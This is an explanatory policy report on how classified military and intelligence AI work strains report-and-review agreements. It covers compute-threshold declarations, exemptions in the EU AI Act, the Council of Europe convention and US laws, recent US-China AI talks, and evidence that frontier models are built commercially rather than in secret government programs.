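# Classified military AI programs and the limits of report-and-review AI agreements

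## What is a report-and-review agreement, and what does classified AI work do to it?

A report-and-review agreement is an international agreement under which states formally declare specified holdings, sites or activities, and the other parties or a secretariat examine the declarations. It carries few or no penalties. States have exchanged declarations about nuclear material and armed forces for decades, and in recent years researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence. Reviewers start from a state's declaration, so what they can find out depends heavily on what the state chose to include.

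That dependence becomes a problem when some of the relevant work is secret. A program is classified when a state legally restricts knowledge of its content, and sometimes of its existence, to people with security clearance. Defense ministries and intelligence agencies classify some of their AI work. They keep these projects secret even from most officials in their own government, so the government will not readily describe them to a rival.

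Proposals for AI agreements mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers produce these models in training runs, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model to fit very large bodies of data. The processing power used to train or run AI is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of that year at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

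### The reference case

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a deal between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of compute and accept monitoring of it. This report uses only the reporting duty as its reference case throughout, so two rival states must declare every training run above a set amount of compute.

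The agreement Daley describes is hypothetical. It would not limit what either side builds, but each would give the other warning. It therefore depends on both governments valuing warning more than surprise, and Daley grants that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

### How the mechanism works

The parties first agree on what a state must declare. In the reference case, they have to set the threshold, decide which chips count, and agree how to add up the compute in a training run that a developer splits among several sites or companies. They also have to revise the threshold from time to time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and some newer models improve by computing longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

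Each state then gathers the data at home. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters hold many of the records, so national law has to require them to keep logs and hand them over. Daley would require records that reveal any tampering. Classified work causes problems even before other states see the declaration, because the office that compiles it may not be cleared to know about the work.

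Next the state files its declaration, and the reviewers compare it with earlier filings and with what they know from elsewhere. Some of that knowledge comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence a state uses to check others without their help. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. The reviewers send questions, the state answers, and the parties discuss any remaining discrepancies.

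Many verification systems go further than a plain report-and-review agreement, which ends at the discussion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, carries out checks called safeguards on civilian nuclear programs. According to a tutorial by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, inspectors install cameras and seals, take samples, confirm the physical stock of nuclear material and return to check the seals. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report the state for non-compliance. Daley's secretariat could also request managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let the host hide secrets unrelated to compliance.

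A report-and-review agreement is closely related to a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information or contacts, such as a hotline, meant to reduce fear and miscalculation without limiting forces. A required declaration can serve the same purpose, but unlike a hotline, it also creates a written statement that other governments can later prove false.

### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. Reviewing a declaration tests correctness fairly well but completeness poorly.

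Suppose a state declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. One H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision usual in training, so the whole cluster peaks at 10<sup>19</sup>. Real runs fall short of the peak, and at 40 percent of it the declared run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the state reported nine days, reviewers could challenge the figure without an inspection, because the cluster would need about eleven and a half days even at full speed.

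The same arithmetic helps somewhat in checking whether a report is complete. This cluster could fit about a dozen such runs into a year, so a state that declares the cluster and only one run on it still has about eleven months of the cluster's time to explain. But the arithmetic can't be applied to a second cluster that the state never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task along these lines. Verifiers must check that declared uses of compute are what the state claims, that nothing else ran in the data centers they know about, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Technical research has concentrated on sites that verifiers already know. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, or short digital fingerprint,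 of all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The method could expose a secret job on a known cluster, but the paper places undeclared clusters "fully outside of the scope".

The wider literature has the same gap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding unknown ones. Under the control regime they describe, most existing chips would become known through declarations by their owners' governments. They expect finding the rest to be the first part of the regime to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

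Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the IAEA, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about the first 20 years of comprehensive safeguards, the agency in practice checked mainly declared material at declared facilities. Rockwood stresses that this was habit, and that the law had never confined inspectors to what states declared. The discovery of a clandestine weapons program in Iraq in 1991 ended the habit. Since then, the agency's governing bodies have repeatedly affirmed its duty, restated in IAEA (2013), to verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

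The IAEA has a duty to check completeness, but it has acknowledged that it cannot do so effectively unless the state cooperates to a high degree. Even with inspectors, the agency gave its full conclusion, covering undeclared as well as declared material, for only 75 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared.

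Critics of the IAEA's wider role have argued that no one can prove a negative, and the agency agrees that absolute assurance is impossible. Rockwood replies that inspectors can still look for signs of undeclared work and draw a conclusion if they find none. In 2003, the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons program, and it was right. That is good evidence that outsiders can assess whether a country's declarations are complete, though the United Nations Security Council had given the inspectors exceptional powers of access. An AI agreement consisting only of reports and questions would give outsiders less access than the IAEA had before 1991, when its inspectors at least visited the declared sites.

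### What states could declare about AI, and what they must declare now

An AI declaration could start with chips. Because states own many types, they could report their stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. A state could also list its large data centers with their locations and power supply, its training runs above the threshold, the safety tests it had completed, and any serious incidents. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and five include reporting on how owners use their compute.

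*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches a fuller version based on nuclear safeguards. States would attest to a model's type, size and total training compute, to the completion of safety evaluations before release, and to limits on where and how anyone may use the model. Events such as a missed report, a credible tip from a third party, or a pattern of compute use that did not fit the declared work would trigger closer scrutiny. The last two matter for secret programs because they can come from outside the declaration.

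As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires states to declare any of these things. The closest in legal form is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2026), an intergovernmental human rights organization, describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to inventory chips or training runs. It has not yet taken effect. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it.

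The September 2026 summit between the United States and China ended with no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both are confidence-building measures. The channel gives each side a way to talk about an incident, but neither government's announcement obliges it to report its chip stocks or training runs.

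In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle covers conduct and has no declaration attached. The same week, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Broader schemes for governing compute were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

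### Exempted, declared as totals, or hidden

Suppose the reference case were in force and a state carried out eight training runs above the threshold in one year, two of them for an intelligence agency. The state could handle those two in three ways.

The agreement might exempt military, defense or national security work, as some AI laws already do. The state would then list six runs, and its declaration would be correct and, under the agreement's terms, complete.

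The state might instead make an aggregate declaration, which gives totals without sites, users or purposes. It would describe six runs in full and add a line reporting two more, with their combined compute. The rival would learn roughly how much secret training was going on, which is far more than it would learn under an exemption. But it would have little way to check the figure, since the state would have named no site or cluster to compare it with. Totals therefore make a declaration more complete but part of it harder to check. States may accept this because information that proves compliance can also help a rival plan an attack or catch up, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

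The state might instead hide the two runs. They would then form an undeclared program, which is work that a state conceals although an agreement requires it to be declared. This is a breach, whereas the exempted runs were lawful. In both cases the rival government receives the same accurate report of six runs, and it cannot tell from the report whether the other two were lawfully exempted or illegally hidden.

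An exemption for national security work matters when evidence comes from outside the declarations. Without an exemption, a satellite image of a large unlisted cluster in operation gives the rival grounds to demand an explanation, and refusing to give one would look bad. With an exemption, the state can reply that the site does national security work, which may be true, and the agreement gives the rival no right to check. Negotiators cannot easily solve this by limiting the exemption to particular buildings because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. A state could train a commercial model there, call the run a defense project, and leave it out of its declaration.

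## Which AI laws and agreements already exempt military and intelligence work?

Several AI laws and agreements already contain military or national security exemptions, and a government that wanted to keep its intelligence training runs out of the reference case could borrow their wording. An exemption may depend on the purpose of the work, the agency doing it, the kind of system, or the subject under discussion. Some of these criteria let a government lawfully leave out far more than others.

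### The EU's AI Act and the word "exclusively"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a reporting rule close to the reference case. A company that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notice goes to a regulator rather than a rival state, but the duty to report is legally binding.

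Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work, but it does not cover systems that also serve other purposes.

Recital 24 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the articles, deals with mixed uses. For example, a company might make software that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs.

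- If the company sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells the same product to an army and a police force, the product falls under the Act and the company must comply. The army's own use stays exempt.
- If the army takes a version made for traffic planners and adapts it, the army's use is again exempt.
- If the army lends its own software to a flood-relief agency, even temporarily, the software comes under the Act, and the agency has to make it compliant.

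A company can't escape the Act by adding a defense ministry as a customer. But the Commission learns only about the product, not how the army uses it, and the use is what a rival would care about.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", and the Act treats general-purpose models as separate from the systems built on them. On a literal reading, a developer that sells a model commercially in the EU must notify the Commission even if an intelligence service also uses that model. A ministry that trains a model for its own use does not have to, because the duty applies to those who place models on the market.

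A model that a contractor trains to order for a single ministry falls in between. A regulator could argue that delivering it counts as supplying the market, and that an exemption for AI systems doesn't cover models. The ministry could answer that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work. Recital 24 doesn't mention general-purpose models, so it doesn't resolve the question.

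The Act also leaves out most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. This exemption applies whether or not the work is secret. It covers a good deal of secret work because training counts as development, and a model that never leaves a classified network may never reach any market.

### The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force, treats intelligence and defense differently. Under Article 3, a party can choose whether to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", including the work of its intelligence agencies. If it chooses not to, it must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its democratic institutions.

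Article 3 allows no such choice for defense. It ends with the words "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". This exclusion comes from the organization's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defense outside its work altogether.

The convention's "related to" is also looser than the EU AI Act's "exclusively". A system that one agency uses both to screen travelers and to look for foreign spies has a purpose outside national security, so its provider would have to comply with the AI Act. Under the convention, a government could argue that the whole project relates to national security.

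Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and private companies. A party that uses the national security exemption can leave its intelligence agencies out of these reports. Each party must also file a statement explaining how it will deal with private companies, but Article 3 does not require a party to declare that it is using the national security exemption. Readers of a thin report might therefore not know whether the country has little AI in its security services or has chosen not to discuss it.

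The two AI bodies that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025 have mandates that cover only non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the technology's risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither body collects declarations from states, so states would not be filing reports on military AI with them even without the exclusion. But the exclusion means that the one scientific body on AI with a worldwide mandate will not study the military programs that rivals would most need to understand for an agreement between them.

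The General Assembly handles military AI separately. A December 2024 resolution invited states to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI, which they can do without disclosing any of their systems.

### American rules: companies report to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. These summaries are unusual because they include unreleased models.

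Government work can avoid scrutiny in two ways. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer does not have to assess the risks of its model's use in lawful military missions. Companies may also remove material from their published documents to protect national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as national security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

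New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let companies redact information that federal law controls, which would include classified information. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The California and New York laws put duties on companies, some of which also sell to the Pentagon. A federal agency that trained a model on its own cluster would not have to report to either state. The laws also don't require companies to list their training runs or name their government customers, so even perfect filings would not amount to a national declaration.

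The United States briefly had a reporting requirement closer to the reference case. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The arrangements that replaced it are less formal. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing power. In practice the government has been firmer, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's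 request.

On September 29, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order adopting the term did not change the legal definition of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

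All of this moves information from companies to the American government, but none of it obliges the government to describe its own models. The public also knows little about the testing framework. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Seeing leading models a month before release could let the US government accurately declare the country's most advanced commercial models under a future agreement, without waiting for Congress to pass a reporting law. But a government that keeps the terms of that access from its own citizens is unlikely to tell Beijing much about its classified work.

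Federal agencies also have to report their own use of AI, with exemptions that depend on the agency and the system. Civilian agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI. A White House memorandum of March 2024 excused the Defense Department from listing its uses one by one, but still required it to publish aggregate figures for the uses the memorandum covered. The memorandum did not apply to "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, for command of military forces and inside weapons. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum that also excludes national security systems.

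Agencies that work in secret can still inventory their AI. A separate Biden administration framework of October 2024 required defense and intelligence agencies to list their high-impact AI uses each year and send the list to the president's national security adviser. Any international declaration of classified work would draw on this kind of inventory, but the framework kept this one inside the government.

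### Agreements about military AI

Some agreements deal only with military AI and so do not exempt it, but none of them requires a state to report any particular system, site or training run.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states agree to test military AI, train the people who use it, keep senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and build in ways to switch systems off when they don't behave as intended. They also agree to release appropriate information about how they are doing this, but each state decides what is appropriate, and nobody reviews what it releases.

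Support from the United States and China has weakened at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries supported the closing document at The Hague in 2023, only the United States did in Seoul in 2024, and neither signed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

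The two largest military powers did not sign the A Coruña declaration, a non-binding list of 20 points that included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and risk assessment. Officials attributed the reluctance to sign to uncertainty about the transatlantic alliance and fear of losing a competitive edge. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments favor responsible use but fear that a rival will get ahead while they hold back. If the two powers won't sign general principles that carry no duty to report, a binding duty to declare classified training runs is a long way off. Their refusal to join a group of 85 does not rule out a bilateral deal, though, since each side would get something specific from the other.

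The United States and China have a short, recent record of talks and agreements on AI. In 2024 they reached an understanding that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, their leaders set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

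The published terms of the channel are a sentence or two long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' versions, which match closely, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised a further exchange by November, and China's State Council promised one in November. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

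Seven weeks later these gaps remained. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted each government to have a quick way of alerting the other when something went seriously wrong with one of its models, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no one had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The published wording does not exclude military models from the channel, but it does not require governments to report them either, so a state already has the discretion that an exemption would give it. The two militaries may also talk separately. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If a classified model caused an accident, officials would have to decide whether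 to raise it through the AI channel, the military one, both or neither.

### What came of the November dialogue

In early October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Bessent gave more detail on November 10, in a speech ahead of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue would involve sharing methods of testing AI. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing a testing method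 does not require a state to disclose which models it has tested, so a government could take part fully without mentioning its classified models.

Trump and Xi met on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

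The main AI result to become public was the understanding on human involvement, which Bessent disclosed in a television interview the next day. Bessent worded it in more than one way, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

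The first of these commitments could cover a drone's choice of target or a computer's decision to block a network intrusion. The other two could leave both decisions to a machine as long as a person had approved the operation. Without a written text, neither government could show that the other had broken the understanding, and either could run a classified program under whichever reading it preferred.

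Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue, or any agreed document from it. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two leaders are due to meet again.

### How the exemptions differ

An exemption based on purpose has to be applied case by case, and someone can at least question whether the purpose was genuine. An exemption based on the user is easier to apply, because outsiders can usually tell whether the Defense Department or a hospital is running a system. It is also easier to exploit, because a government can move a project to the exempt agency. Exemptions for particular types of system depend on an official label. Excluding military AI as a subject is the broadest exemption, because it keeps the topic off the agenda and leaves no occasion to dispute a particular case.

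| Rule | What the exemption follows | What stays unreported |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose, which must be exclusively military, defense or national security | Systems made only for those purposes, and military use of civilian systems |
| Council of Europe convention | Purpose for national security, subject matter for defense | All defense AI, and intelligence AI unless a party chooses to include it |
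| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Subject matter | All military AI, though neither body collects declarations |
| California's SB 53 | User | Catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity, and details redacted for national security |
| US agency inventories | User and system | The Defense Department's individual uses, and all national security systems |

Each of these rules could miss the two intelligence runs in the reference case, for different reasons. If the agency trained its own models, the EU exemption would hardly matter, because the agency would never have put a model on the market. If it bought access to a commercial model, the developer would already have reported the training run to the Commission, and only the agency's use of the model would go unreported.

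### The case for exemptions and the case against

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the legal reasons for exempting military and national security work. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which limits the Union's authority to regulate it. The national security exemption is also based on the specific operational needs of that work. For military AI, the recital cites public international law as the more suitable framework, especially where lethal force is involved.

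The argument that regulators lack authority over military and intelligence work is strong inside the EU but weak elsewhere. EU member states never gave the EU control of their intelligence services, whereas the United States and China would be binding themselves in an AI agreement, and states have often accepted treaty limits on their own armed forces. Nuclear safeguards also exempt submarine fuel, but the negotiators chose to include that exemption, and sovereignty did not require it.

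The argument for leaving military AI to the law of war is partly sound, because that law already governs how armed forces may use weapons and a consumer-safety regulator would be poorly suited to replace it. But the law of war requires very little reporting. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but it does not have to publish the review or tell another state that the weapon exists. Military AI that is moved from the AI Act to the law of war therefore goes from some reporting requirements to almost none.

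Secrecy is the most serious reason for these exemptions, because a report can leak or help an adversary. But a law can protect secrets without a full exemption. The AI Act itself requires police and border agencies to register certain high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The same approach could work for some national security systems where everyone trusts the registrar, but the United States and China have no registrar that both would trust with a list of secret models.

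Exempting defense can also make an agreement easier to reach. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention, which leaves defense out, but refused the A Coruña declaration, which dealt only with military AI. These decisions fit the view that governments accept AI rules more readily when their armed forces are not covered, but two cases can't prove it, especially since the US administration changed between them.

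In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the EU made the exemption too broad. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. EU rules apply once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, however, exempts the work no matter who does it. Because the court's rulings on the treaties rank above ordinary legislation, Vogiatzoglou thinks a future judgment could narrow the exemption.

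Member states also have no common definition of national security, and the court separates it from public security largely by how serious and immediate the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can't apply that test while building a system, because it does not yet know which threats the system will meet. Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, have also criticized the exemption, partly because they fear governments will stretch it to ordinary matters such as border control. The Pegasus affair, in which European governments used commercial spyware and invoked national security to avoid scrutiny, lends some support to that fear.

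Vogiatzoglou does not expect the exemption to make the law ineffective. EU data protection rules still apply when a system uses personal data from private companies. A supplier selling to both exempt and ordinary customers might have to build separate versions, and the Act's requirements are basic enough that avoiding them may not be worth the expense. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the exemption may serve mainly as a show of power by the member states.

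That reassurance holds for companies, which have to make a profit. It is much weaker for a state that wants to hide a capability from a rival, because the state benefits from the secrecy and can pay for a separate version. The critics also worry mainly about people's rights, which courts can protect after the fact. In a report-and-review agreement, the harm is the loss of warning, which a court can't restore later.

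Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a system made for an exempt purpose comes under the Act once somebody uses it for another one. If negotiators copied that approach into the reference case, a state could train a general-purpose model for its intelligence service, lawfully leave it out of the declaration, and release a civilian version a year later. The state would have to declare the training run at that point, and the declaration would be accurate, but the rival would have gone a year without the warning that the agreement was supposed to provide.

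## Is the most advanced AI built in commercial laboratories or in classified programs?

When a state leaves intelligence work out of its declaration, how much warning its rivals lose depends on who trains its best models. Almost all the public evidence suggests that companies train the most advanced models. In the United States, the armed forces and intelligence agencies get their most capable models from firms that also sell to the public. Since the summer of 2026, though, the American government has gained a growing say over company models and research that the public never sees.

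### Four meanings of "classified AI"

People use "classified AI" for at least four arrangements. A company could declare a lot about some of them and nothing about others.

A company trains a hosted model for the ordinary market, and an agency runs a copy on a secret network. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way. Fortune (2026) traced the arrangement to a 2024 deal with Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure platforms and cloud. In the reference case, as under the EU's AI Act, the developer's report would cover the training run but not which agencies use the model, for what purposes, or how much compute they use to run it.

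A tuned model has been trained further on secret data, usually in a much smaller run than the original. The developer could declare the original run, but the tuning would probably go unreported. Tuning that took 1 percent of the compute of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would use 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's reporting threshold. The tuned model might still do things that the declared one can't. An agency could also tune an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without the developer knowing.

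A commissioned model is trained from scratch by a company to a government's specification. The company holds all the records, so it could describe the training run as exactly as any commercial one, but a classified contract might forbid it from doing so. Some of the computing done on a known cluster would then be unaccounted for.

No public contract orders a frontier training run of this kind. The closest documents are those that Biddle (2026) obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build military prototypes, which became the basis of tools on classified networks. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information.

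*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a later version of OpenAI's contract requests a special model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final agreement includes those words. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Whether or not the signed version includes them, the Pentagon wanted a company to change how a model behaves, which is well short of ordering a new one.

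The fourth arrangement is a state-built model, which a government trains in its own facility with its own staff or cleared contractors. Only the state could report the training run, although the chip maker would know that it had sold the chips. There is no public evidence that any government has trained a frontier model this way.

### The evidence that the frontier is commercial

Companies spend far more on computing than armed forces do. The company figures below come from Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, and the Pentagon budget requests come from the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, an April 2026 Breaking Defense report, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

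| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to about $740 billion | Data centers, chips and other equipment for all their businesses |
| Pentagon request for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", fiscal 2027 | $102.5 billion | A broad category of new military technology |
| Pentagon request for its autonomous warfare group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Mostly drones and the software that coordinates them |
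| Pentagon request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | The military's own AI infrastructure |
| Pentagon prototype contracts with four AI companies, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | Military versions of company models |

These amounts are not strictly comparable. The companies' total includes much more than AI training, the Pentagon requests may overlap and need approval from Congress, and secret budgets are missing. Even so, the one request that is plainly for AI infrastructure is less than 1 percent of what four companies planned to spend in one year. That item had no funding in the two previous fiscal years.

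But $4.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s if each costs about $40,000 installed, including its share of the servers, network and building. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, they could finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days, or one of 10<sup>26</sup> in a month. The military could therefore stay well behind the leading companies and still carry out many runs that the reference case would require it to declare.

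The Pentagon's purchases also suggest that it has no equivalent AI of its own. On May 1, 2026, it agreed to put AI systems from seven companies on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-weight models (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In June, a national security directive told defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers.

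The Pentagon had recently seen the risk of relying on one supplier. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing Claude.

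A source close to Palantir told the magazine that installing a different model was simple, but the work around it was slow. Each replacement had to pass security reviews, and people who had learned Claude's typical mistakes had to learn a new set. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on September 10, more than six months after the order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move was about 90 percent complete. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

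The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. This is evidence that the government had no model of its own comparable to Claude, since that would have been an obvious time to use one. It is weaker evidence against secret models in general, because an agency might keep one for a narrow mission and refuse to lend it out for general use.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which does the country's code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping, should be among the agencies most likely to have a hidden lead in AI. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, despite the Pentagon's blacklist. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that officials told The New York Times the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to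 see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency chose a company's product for work close to its own specialty, which makes a hidden government lead harder to believe in, though the use was only experimental.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had joined the tools approved there for unclassified work, so the comparison is not evidence about models on secret networks. The official also complained about the platform itself, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email.

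Michael made a separate comparison that did concern military operations. He said that users of Maven, a Palantir system that the Pentagon had already moved off Claude, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success, but all the models he compared were commercial.

### How the government's role is growing

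The best company models are often not the ones on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center, has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some of them on models that had never come out, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The existence of unreleased models would not by itself undermine the reference case, which covers them too, but it would be a problem if the government could order a company to keep a model secret.

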